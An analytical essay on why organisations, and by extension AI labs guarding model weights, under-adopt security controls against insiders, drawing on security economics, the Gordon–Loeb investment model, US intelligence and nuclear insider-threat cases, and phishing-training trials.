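*The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework (SPAF)* (Das, Faklaris and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why people reject expert advice and sorts the obstacles into three groups. People may not know about the threat or the remedy (awareness), may not think the remedy is worth the trouble (motivation), or may be unable to use it correctly (ability). Das and colleagues argue that most attempts to change behaviour address only one or two of these, which would help explain why decades of making software easier to use have achieved so little. In early 2018, fewer than 10 percent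 of Google account holders had turned on a second login factor.

Motivation is especially hard to maintain because employees notice every interruption security causes but see no result when it works. The essay *Usability is not enough* compares security to insurance, which people buy now against a harm that may never come.

Staff at an AI lab presumably have fewer problems with awareness and ability than most people. Zou and colleagues found that people with a background in both computing and security adopted more protections than people with neither. Motivation is therefore the most likely weak point. Computing and security skills also make it easier for a researcher to get around a control.

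### A researcher's working day

Researchers would notice some of the controls that RAND recommends for model weights far more often than others. The last column of the table is inferred from what office workers did, not from observations of labs.

| Control | What a researcher notices | Tempting shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorization | A wait for a colleague, who also loses time | The colleague approves without reading |
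| Approved-software list | A new tool won't run until someone reviews it | Do the work on a less protected machine |
| Compartmentalization | Other teams' code and results are out of reach | Borrow a login, or ask a friend for the file |
| Approval for each new copy of the weights | A delay before an experiment can start | Keep an old copy |
| Hardware key | A touch at login, and more during work on the weights | Leave a session open |
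| Egress limit | Nothing, until a large transfer stops | Move the data in small pieces |
| Access logs, encrypted storage | Almost nothing | None worth the trouble |

Several of these shortcuts would defeat the control completely. A local copy on a laptop was a minor policy breach at the multinational, but at a lab it could be a stray copy of the weights. A borrowed login lets someone past access limits and puts the wrong name in the logs, which makes a real insider harder to spot.

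How much a control gets in the way also depends on the person's job. Confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs, makes little difference to someone who only needs the model's answers, but it could stop the work of a researcher who needs to read the weights to find out why a training run failed. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave the protected network, might frustrate someone who regularly sends large files to a partner and never affect a colleague who works entirely inside the network. RAND's experts disagreed over whether researchers could still work under tight egress limits and very small access lists.

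A lab can build some limits into hardware so that staff have no way around them. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that rigid technical controls may stop workarounds but leave staff resentful and less willing to accept other rules. The speed of a process may matter as much as its strictness. Thirty-eight employees at the multinational had improvised because IT support or access set-up was slow. A lab that reviewed new software within an hour would therefore give its researchers much less reason to evade the review than one that took a month.

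The lab can also reserve its most burdensome controls for the few dozen people who handle the weights. But almost all research staff handle research insights, so compartmentalizing those insights would interrupt most of the staff every day.

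## Why do firms leave known protections unbuilt?

Employees skip security rules that take up their time and mainly protect their employer. Companies have a similar reason to leave whole protections unbuilt, because they pay for the protection while other people may suffer much of the harm when it is missing. Economists call such harm to others an externality. Since about 2000, researchers in the economics of information security have used externalities and a few other standard ideas to explain why companies that understand a protection still don't buy it.

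### Who carries the loss

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) begins with fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than the European banks but suffered much less fraud. According to *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006), staff at British banks became careless because they knew nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but a lack of spending can't explain the higher fraud in Europe.

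Computer owners behave in much the same way. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) applies the point to companies. Because others bear part of the damage from a cyberattack, a company can rationally spend less on security than would be best for society.

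Protections spread more easily when whoever installs them gets the benefit. Anderson and Moore cite SSH, which secures logins to distant computers, and IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks. A company could use either one internally straight away, so adoption spread firm by firm. Secure versions of the internet's address and routing systems spread less easily, because they do little for the first adopters until many others join.

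An AI lab has some reason to spend money on guarding its model weights, because doing so protects its own business. But if thieves used the stolen model to attack hospitals or banks, the lab would bear only part of the harm. Its efforts may also achieve little if other labs are careless. Anderson and Moore describe a medieval city in which each family guards one stretch of the wall, so everyone's safety depends on the laziest family. Likewise, a thief who would accept any of several similar models can pick the least protected lab, so the public benefits less from the other labs' precautions.

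### Buyers who can't see the difference

Companies might still invest in security if customers paid extra for it, but customers often don't. Anderson explains why with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. In the example, 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers who expect an even chance of either will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

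Any software vendor can claim that its product is secure, and buyers have little reason to believe it, so they won't pay more for a careful vendor's product. Anderson and Moore add that often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. Outside evaluators could help, but vendors who choose and pay their own evaluator tend to look for a lenient one.

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models this problem mathematically. Firms in the model protect themselves and their clients, but the clients can't observe how much each firm spends. Firms can try to signal their spending to attract business, but they still invest too little. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum for spending or by making firms bear losses that would otherwise fall on clients.

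Hidden quality and externalities reinforce each other at an AI lab. A business that rents access to a model can't inspect how the lab guards the weights. Even if it could, it would care more about protecting its own data, because the theft of the model wouldn't necessarily harm the business. Better information alone therefore probably wouldn't make customers pay for strong protection of the weights.

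### Rewards for shipping first

Security also takes time, and some markets heavily reward speed. A computer platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, because developers write programs for the platform with the most users, and those programs attract more users. Switching is expensive, so the company that gets ahead may keep its customers for years. Anderson describes the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and argues that it is perfectly rational in such a market.

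Strict security can even make a young platform less attractive. Windows NT had controls on what each program could access, but developers found it easier to write applications that ran with an administrator's full powers, which made the controls largely irrelevant. Enforcing them would have made developers' work harder just when Microsoft needed their programs. Anderson and Moore say platform companies commonly ignore security while building their market position and add it later, sometimes in excess, to lock customers in.

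AI labs also compete to release models early, though customers may find it easier to switch between models than between operating systems. The pressure to release early therefore depends partly on how much a few months' lead is worth.

A security budget is also hard to defend because managers, like employees, see what the controls cost but not what they prevent. Insurers could help by collecting claims data and charging careless companies more, but Anderson and Moore found the market for cyber-insurance underdeveloped in 2006. One reason was that a single flaw in widely used software could lead many customers to file claims at once.

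### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend if it cares only about its own expected costs. Suppose that a breach would cost the company L, and that the chance of one is v if the company adds nothing to its existing protection. Additional spending of z lowers the chance to S(z, v). The company then expects to pay

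z + S(z, v) × L

and should choose the z that makes this total as small as possible.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces risk by less than the previous dollar did. A sensible company therefore stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar, even though some risk remains.

To get further, they had to choose formulas for S. They studied two families:

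- v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how well spending works;
- v^(αz + 1), which makes highly vulnerable information very expensive to protect.

For both families, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss without extra protection (vL), and is often much lower. When β equals 1 in the first formula, the maximum is 25 percent.

Under the second formula, a firm can reasonably give up on protecting its most exposed information. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, where L is $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is between about 10 and 70 percent. They also mention a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost more than it saves. The same may be true of some of an AI lab's research insights, which many employees carry in their heads.

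### An example with invented numbers

These figures are invented. Suppose an AI lab faces a 20 percent chance that someone will steal its model weights, so v = 0.2. Spending z on security lowers the chance to v/(1 + az), where a is 1 per $100 million. The first $100 million halves the chance to 10 percent, but the next $100 million lowers it only to 6.7 percent.

The lab wants to minimize vL/(1 + az) + z. At the best level of spending, one more dollar saves exactly one dollar:

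avL/(1 + az)² = 1

Rearranging gives the answer:

z = (√(avL) − 1)/a

If a theft would cost the lab $5 billion in lost sales and a lost lead over its rivals, avL is 10, and the square root of 10 is about 3.16. The lab should spend about $216 million, which leaves a 6.3 percent chance of theft.

Suppose the thieves would use the model to do harm, and the total loss to everyone, including the lab, would be $100 billion. The same formula gives spending of about $1.3 billion, which leaves a 1.4 percent chance of theft. The table also shows two smaller losses.

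| Loss that the decision-maker counts | Best spending | Remaining chance of theft | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Nothing | 20% | 0% |
| $2 billion | $100 million | 10% | 25% |
| $5 billion | $216 million | 6.3% | 22% |
| $100 billion | $1.3 billion | 1.4% | 7% |

The lab's managers in this example are careful, and they know both the risk and exactly how much each dollar of security spending reduces it. They may also know about the harm to everyone else. But raising the budget from $216 million to $1.3 billion would cost the lab about $1.1 billion and reduce its own expected loss by only $245 million. The same increase would reduce the expected loss to everyone, including the lab, by $4.9 billion. A lab that looks after only its own interests will stop at $216 million unless something such as liability, regulation or its managers' consciences makes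 it count other people's losses too.

The lab also wouldn't learn much from experience, because it would most likely see nothing go wrong even if it saved the money. It would avoid a theft 80 percent of the time with no extra spending, compared with 94 percent if it spent the $216 million.

The $100 billion loss is larger than Gordon and Loeb meant their model to cover. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets because they assumed the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes. People facing disaster usually pay extra to avoid it, so the public might want more than $1.3 billion of protection. The lab might also spend more than $216 million if losing $5 billion could ruin it.

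*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives the same kind of square-root formula for companies that deploy AI. In that model, too, a company spends nothing on defence when the possible loss and the AI's capabilities are too small to justify it.

### Is 37 percent really a ceiling?

Gordon and Loeb proved their 37 percent limit only for the formulas they studied, and left open whether it held more widely. Willemson showed that it doesn't in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006). He started with a formula in which spending enough removes the threat completely, and explained how to adapt it to meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. The best amount to spend could then approach 50 percent of the expected loss. When he dropped one condition about the curve's smoothness, it could approach 100 percent.

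Willemson notes that Kjell Hausken had already exceeded the limit by departing further from the original assumptions. In some of Hausken's formulas, early spending achieves little and later spending achieves much more. This pattern may describe protecting model weights better than a steady decline in returns does, since a thief needs only one gap. A lab that closed half the gaps might gain very little safety. If so, a moderate budget could be the worst choice, and a lab unwilling to pay for thorough protection might rationally do almost nothing.

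Gordon and Loeb's model assumes a fixed probability of attack, an assumption other researchers have dropped. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits, and finds that a defender may do best to spend as much as the full potential loss. Small differences in the system's initial weakness can determine whether the defender should spend heavily or spend nothing. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) lets attacks come in bursts, as they often do after someone discovers a flaw. In its simulations, companies that adjusted their spending as attacks arrived did better than those that followed a fixed plan.

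The limit has nevertheless survived as a rule of thumb. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) points out that it isn't universal, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it as a general result and advises companies to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling AI agents. A lab that followed this advice would be making an assumption about how quickly extra security spending stops helping, and nobody appears to have measured this for model weights.

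Gordon and Loeb showed that, under their general assumptions, the best level of security spending rises with the loss, whatever the exact formula. A company that counts only part of the loss will therefore spend less than one that counts all of it. This argument about externalities doesn't depend on the 37 percent limit.

### Controls that exist mainly for show

All of these models assume that spending buys protection, but the British banks spent more than the American ones and suffered more fraud. Some organisations practise symbolic adoption, buying a control because regulators, customers or investors expect it but leaving their daily work unchanged. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) compares this to putting an alarm company's sticker on a house that has no alarm. A hospital, for example, might keep an outdated form of wireless encryption, or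 install a system without training anyone to use it. Symbolic adoption is tempting because outsiders can see that an organisation has a control much more easily than they can tell whether it provides any protection.

Angst and colleagues studied more than 5,000 US hospitals between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many security technologies each hospital used from a list that included firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. They then matched these counts to 938 breaches, most of them from a public list. Hospitals with more of the technologies had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They considered whether breaches had prompted the purchases, but tests that shifted the timing by a year or more gave much the same result.

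Because Angst and colleagues couldn't observe how seriously each hospital took its controls, they used a statistical model to divide hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over time. They interpreted one group as symbolic adopters and the other as substantive adopters. In the symbolic group, having more security technologies was associated with a growing chance of a breach. In the substantive group, the chance rose at first, then levelled off after about a year, which the researchers attribute to the time staff need to absorb new systems. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious hospitals, and to belong to smaller hospital groups. Teaching hospitals were more often substantive adopters, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

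The study is stronger evidence that buying tools isn't enough than that symbolic adoption is the reason. The researchers used the breach records to form the groups, so it isn't surprising that one group's breaches rose faster. Hospitals with more tools may also have detected more of their breaches, had more data worth stealing, or attracted hackers by advertising their defences. The researchers also counted a breach at one hospital in a chain as a breach at every hospital in the chain. In their model, the yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher in the symbolic group by 2013, but only about 2 percent of all hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group was probably small.

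*Where is IT in Information Security?* reached a similar conclusion from a different set of companies. Over eight years, it followed 260 companies listed on US stock exchanges and found that spending on security measures may not prevent breaches unless awareness of threats and defences grows too.

### Spending by choice and under pressure

Security spending did appear to help in another study of hospitals, depending on when and why they spent the money. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes how he and Juhee Kwon followed 2,386 US hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested before they had a breach went on to have fewer security failures than those that invested in response to one, and their spending was more cost-effective.

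Kwon and Johnson found that the benefit of early investment was stronger at the state level, which they took as a sign that one hospital's security also helps others. A hospital has little reason to count that benefit when it sets its own budget. Kwon and Johnson also found that early investment did less good when it was made under outside pressure, and concluded that voluntary spending has more effect than forced spending.

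This doesn't prove that compulsion makes a control less effective. Hospitals that invest early and by choice may have better managers, who would have prevented more breaches anyway. But the pattern is what symbolic adoption would produce, since a hospital that buys a system to satisfy a rule can stop once it has done so. The same researchers' *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) looked at hospitals that had formally declared that they met a federal standard for using electronic records, and found no link between these declarations and malicious breaches by insiders.

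In the invented example, symbolic adoption would reduce *a*, the effect of each dollar. Suppose the lab spent the same $216 million mainly to reassure customers and officials, and each dollar was only a quarter as effective. The chance of theft would then be 13 percent instead of 6.3 percent, and the lab would have to spend about $865 million to reduce it to 6.3 percent.

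## Have organisations with the most to lose controlled their own insiders?

A company that bears only part of the harm from a theft has a reason to spend too little on preventing it. Intelligence agencies and nuclear forces should have less of this problem, because keeping secrets and weapons safe is part of their job, they vet their staff, and a serious leak damages them. If high stakes were enough to make organisations control their insiders, these should have been the first to do so. Official investigators have published enough about several American cases to test this.

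### The 2011 order

In April 2000 a Defense Department team made 59 recommendations for protecting the department's information systems from insiders. Ten years later Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, leaked hundreds of thousands of classified documents to the website WikiLeaks. President Barack Obama responded in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes against insider threats. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) required each agency to have a senior official in charge, a trained team with access to the relevant records, monitoring of activity on classified networks, and awareness training for staff.

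The deadline was May 2013. That month Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, finished copying sensitive documents. Investigators later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million. The order had made the NSA one of the bodies responsible for checking other agencies' safeguards.

Progress was slow elsewhere too. *Insider Threats* (2015), a report by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined six parts of the Defense Department and found that two met all the minimum standards by January 2015. Only three had worked out what normal activity on their networks looked like, a step that makes unusual activity easier to spot and that the team in 2000 had already recommended. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2015) found that the military services didn't yet fully comply with the monitoring rules either,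 partly because the department hadn't given them guidance or consistent resources. According to GAO, the department issued its implementation plan in July 2019, six years after the deadline.

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile, started its insider-threat programme in 2014. More than eight years later it still fell short on seven of the 26 detailed standards, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023). Officials didn't know how many stand-alone classified networks the department had, so they couldn't tell how many went unmonitored. They had produced no annual report since the one for 2017 because, they said, they were waiting for outside reviews to finish. Two offices shared the programme, and neither ran all of it. The department had paid NASA about $1.3 million for technical help, but NASA ended its review in 2021 because the department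 had made so little progress on its recommendations.

Despite these failures, the department has other protections against an employee stealing a warhead. It continuously evaluates people who handle nuclear explosives and requires authorised staff to keep each other or the weapon in view. The new programme was meant to connect and extend such protections, but that work lagged. By spring 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations, four of them because the department had rewritten its internal order in December 2024. The clearer order is progress, but it isn't evidence that the department now monitors the networks it had left unmonitored.

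### What the NSA fixed after Snowden

In June 2013, soon after learning of Snowden's leaks, the NSA began a programme of 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. Two years later it told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked for a check, which the Department of Defense Inspector General published as *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). Auditors visited four sites and examined seven measures they considered especially important for limiting what insiders could do. Most of these concerned privileged users, such as system administrators.

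| Measure | What auditors found |
|---|---|
| Create tiers of administrator access | Done |
| Count administrators and remove access they don't need | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks stood unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Add a second login step for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users still lacked it |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively; the software didn't cover all of them |
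| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not done; the number rose |

In July 2013, about a month after it began cutting the number of privileged users, the NSA reported that the cut was complete. But it had never known how many privileged users it had. Officials had tracked them by hand in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. The agency withdrew privileged access from a group of users and made them reapply and explain why they needed it. This gave the agency a baseline, which it reported as a reduction. The number then climbed steadily as more people enrolled.

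Much the same happened with the people allowed to use removable media. The NSA's list of these people had become corrupted in the months before the leak. In early 2014 the agency made everyone reapply, compared the number of applications with an old estimate that officials admitted they couldn't support, and declared that it had reduced the number of users. Over the following year it approved more and more people.

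The Department of Defense Inspector General blamed the lack of a plan. A senior NSA technology official told the auditors that the agency had been more concerned with taking an action than with assessing specific risks. The agency did not assess those risks until April 2016. The NSA wanted the auditors to soften that passage. It argued that the emergency had called for quick, tactical steps, described its progress as "a good news story" and pointed out that nobody can eliminate insider risk. The auditors agreed that the risk can't be eliminated and that the agency had reduced some of it. They had chosen their seven measures because they were important, so the results don't show how many of the other 33 were unfinished.

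Outsiders learned about this in June 2017, when the inspector general released a redacted copy in response to a freedom-of-information request (Government Executive, 2017).

### The CIA's unmonitored network

While the NSA was still working through its list, a CIA employee stole the CIA's hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It estimated that the employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The range is so wide because nobody had been monitoring users on the network where programmers built the tools.

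The CIA had been an early leader in securing its main office network. But individual units, citing speed and special needs, ran separate systems for their own missions and decided for themselves how to police them. On the hacking unit's network, users shared administrator passwords, removable drives had no effective controls, and old data stayed available indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools weren't compartmentalized. The network had nevertheless passed its official certification and met every agency requirement then in force.

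The CIA found out about the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The investigators wrote that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. They also admitted that the CIA had been too slow to introduce safeguards it knew it needed after leaks at other agencies. They attributed the delay in monitoring these separate networks to spending choices and cultural resistance. No single officer had the power to keep every system secure, so nobody was accountable.

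The investigators judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished tools. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export. This modestly supports RAND's argument that the size of model weights can help to protect them.

The rest of the case is less encouraging for AI labs, because the computers they use to train and study models are more like the CIA's development network than its office network. Specialists work on them under time pressure, with the most valuable files close at hand. A lab could secure its email and laptops well and still leave these computers poorly protected.

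In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. The investigators' report became public in 2020, after lawyers introduced it as evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

### Colleagues who noticed

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who worked on computer systems at an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts, shared top-secret documents, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with friends on the chat service Discord. His colleagues saw warning signs. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, ten years after the deadline for insider-threat programmes.

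The Air Force inspector general concluded that people in Teixeira's unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action (Stars and Stripes, 2023). They had caught him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop. A few then deliberately kept the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing classified information. According to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023), the Guard punished 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for dereliction of duty. It also removed the wing's commander, and the Air Force gave the intelligence group's mission to other units.

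RAND's advice that staff should learn to report worrying behaviour assumes that people will report what they notice. In this unit, some people understood what they had seen but kept it within the team. Reporting a colleague can immediately ruin his career and damage relationships at work, whereas the leak it is meant to prevent might never happen. AI researchers who like and trust one another would face the same choice.

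### Who put locks on nuclear weapons

The locks on American nuclear weapons have the longest record of all these controls. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The US began to develop them after members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in late 1960 and found American control of the weapons there very weak. A history by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, on Columbia University's website, quotes one account of the tour. According to that account, an allied aircraft with a foreign pilot and working American nuclear weapons stood ready for take-off, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, told the sentry to shoot the bomb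 instead.

The weapons laboratories developed a lock for nuclear weapons, and President John F. Kennedy required its use. He and his national security adviser halted the spread of weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) includes five options from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The narrowest covered a few missiles and the allied aircraft on highest alert. The widest covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces, and would cost about $23 million in total. Kennedy chose the widest in June 1962, with completion expected in August 1964.

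Senior officers were wary of the locks. That September General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that a rushed locking device could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed, the code might never reach the people who needed it. The worry was reasonable, because the committee had found one base that depended on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander. But Lemnitzer wanted locks mainly to control other countries' forces, and saw much less need for them on weapons that only Americans could reach. The committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, agreed, although his committee had started the push for locks.

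According to Bellovin, the military eventually accepted the locks because they let commanders spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, and still control their use. But in 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the defence secretary learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons had no locks. Installation took two more years, so a job that Wiesner had expected to take about two years took roughly 14. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, a type that Wiesner had proposed for some bombs as a temporary measure.

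The locks did get installed, though, and later versions disable the weapon if someone tampers with them. They had several advantages over the insider-threat programmes. A president had ordered them and was willing to hold back weapons until he got them, Congress took a close interest, and each lock was a physical object whose presence an inspector could check.

### The eight zeros

The best-known story about these controls is that the secret code for America's nuclear missiles was 00000000. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton University, maintained that this was the code for Minuteman missiles in the United States until 1977, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that the code had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

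Blair (2015) answered with official documents. In the missile's 1973 operating manual, the normal setting of the eight code switches was 00000000, and the launch checklist included no step for entering anything else. The 1978 manual added that step. He also quoted the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. It describes a plan to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and have higher command send it with a launch order.

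The manuals show how the switches were normally set, while Blair's statement that crews would have left them at zero in a war rests largely on his own and other crew members' experience. More importantly, crews had the code in the room with them before 1977, so it couldn't stop them from launching without permission, whatever its digits were.

Strategic Air Command made the change to save money. It wanted fewer crews working longer hours, so it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. That weakened the rule that two people must watch each other around nuclear weapons, and the new code compensated for this. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it.

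### Twitter's staff tools

Twitter, now X, had less to lose than an intelligence agency, but politicians and governments used it to speak to the public. In 2009 hackers twice gained administrative control of the service, once by guessing a weak password. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found that almost all employees had the same level of control. A settlement finalised in 2011 required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme, with an outside assessment every two years for ten years.

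Twitter continued to have trouble controlling staff access. US prosecutors allege that in 2015 one of its engineers looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts on behalf of Saudi Arabia. In July 2020 a Florida teenager and his accomplices phoned employees, pretended to be from the IT department and sent them to a fake login page. They used the stolen logins to reach internal tools, take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and others, and promote a bitcoin scam. Two former employees told Reuters that more than 1,000 staff and contractors had been able to use such tools earlier that year.

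Twitter then hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known security expert, to run its security, and fired him in January 2022. That summer he told US authorities that about half of the company's employees could still reach the live systems that ran the service and held users' data. He said engineers built and tested software directly on those systems because Twitter had no proper separate environment for it. Twitter called his account a false narrative full of inaccuracies and said it had fired him for poor performance. It also said only engineering and product staff could use the live systems, and only with a specific business reason.

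The 2020 takeover is well documented, but how closely Twitter controlled access two years later remains disputed. Twitter's reply is compatible with Zatko's figure, because engineering and product staff could easily have made up half the company. Twitter and Zatko disagreed mainly about whether requiring a business reason restricted anyone in practice.

### Why high stakes weren't enough

In the Gordon–Loeb model, an organisation is a single decision-maker that weighs its own losses, but the CIA didn't work that way. The agency as a whole would suffer if it lost its hacking tools, but the unit that built them was under pressure to produce more. Most of the managers in charge when the loss became public had joined after the theft. A manager who has to choose between a deadline and a safeguard may lose very little from a breach that would badly damage the organisation.

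This also helps explain why the people with the widest access so often got exceptions. A control on administrators and developers protects more than a control on anyone else, but it also interrupts urgent work, and administrators often run the systems that would enforce it. The CIA's regular security reviews concentrated on privileged users of the office network and left out those on the separate mission systems. At the NSA, the chief information officer agreed to expand the second login step but left some system and network administrators out of his plan.

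Losses made these organisations act. Warnings alone had achieved much less, as the 59 recommendations from 2000 suggest. But after a loss, leaders want results they can report soon, and purging user accounts once is faster than setting up a system to keep the number down. New staff and projects then bring plausible requests for access, while people gradually forget the leak. Controls built into hardware are less likely to weaken in this way, although the Minuteman code was no barrier while it stayed in the launch centre.

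These cases don't show how often such organisations fail. Agencies rarely announce that they have stopped an insider, and they keep their best methods secret. The auditors also looked where they expected trouble; GAO, for example, chose parts of the Defense Department partly because of past incidents there. Some failures are also hidden, because an undetected spy may never appear in any report. The cases can therefore show that high stakes don't guarantee control of insiders, but not that most agencies lack it.

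Comparing what the NSA told Congress with what auditors found is more informative, because it doesn't depend on a leak. The auditors found the unlocked racks by going into the machine rooms, and they discovered that the claimed reduction was false by asking for the numbers before and after. An AI lab that says it has cut the number of people who can reach its model weights is making the same kind of claim, and nobody can check it unless the lab counted those people beforehand and kept the list.

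## Do training, better design, defaults or compulsion change behaviour?

Most large organisations train their staff to spot phishing, partly because regulators and insurers expect it. Companies have also tried rewording their security prompts, turning protections on automatically, and refusing service to anyone who doesn't use them. Researchers have tested training and prompts in large randomized trials, but most of the figures on automatic settings and requirements come from the companies that introduced them.

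### Phishing training

One of the largest trials took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees in 2023. Four randomly chosen groups each saw a different kind of lesson if they clicked on the link, while a fifth group saw only an error page. Security companies call lessons shown after a click embedded training.

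The four training groups clicked less often than the fifth group, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email mattered far more. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a notice to reset their Outlook password, compared with 31 percent for a message about vacation policy. Training also did little against the most convincing emails. It made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation email, though it cut clicks on a warning about a login problem from 3.4 percent to roughly 1.1 percent. By the end, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once.

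An attacker may need only one employee to click. If a phishing email goes to 20 employees, each with an independent 10 percent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88 percent. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points, that falls to 82 percent.

More than half of the visits to the lessons lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of the lessons. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click later than those who were offered one and didn't finish, but this may be because conscientious people are more likely to finish. Making the lessons compulsory might not help much. The hospital system already required a yearly security course, and Ho and colleagues found no link between how recently employees had taken it and how often they clicked.

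The trial covered one employer and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. The error page may also have alerted some people in the untrained group, which would make training look less useful than it is. But trials at other companies were no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed about 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that those who received embedded training clicked more often than those who didn't. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), found a slight benefit from training. But employees who were only sent an email warning of consequences if they failed again did just as well, so the benefit may have come more from the reminder than from the lesson.

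Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a financial technology company to watch training videos before a phishing test, to watch videos and do exercises before it, or to wait until afterward for training. Among the trained employees, 10.5 percent clicked on the fake phishing email, compared with 9.8 percent of the untrained. The title overstates what this can prove, because the untrained group had only 462 people; the company had to train most of its staff to comply with regulations. The result is compatible with training having reduced clicks by about two percentage points, as it did at the hospital system.

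Training might even make some people careless. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 fake-email campaigns at a university with 19,341 faculty and staff. Of the people who clicked on one fake email and were then shown a lesson, 20 percent clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the study estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking without any bad consequence. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson urged people to report suspicious emails or discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people to click.

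Supporters of training can reasonably reply that most of these trials tested a poor version of it. The University of South Florida's *Falling for "fake" phishing* (2025) found in three experiments that people learned better when everyone got an explanation after the test, including those who hadn't clicked. The participants were students, and KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing training, supplied software and funding.

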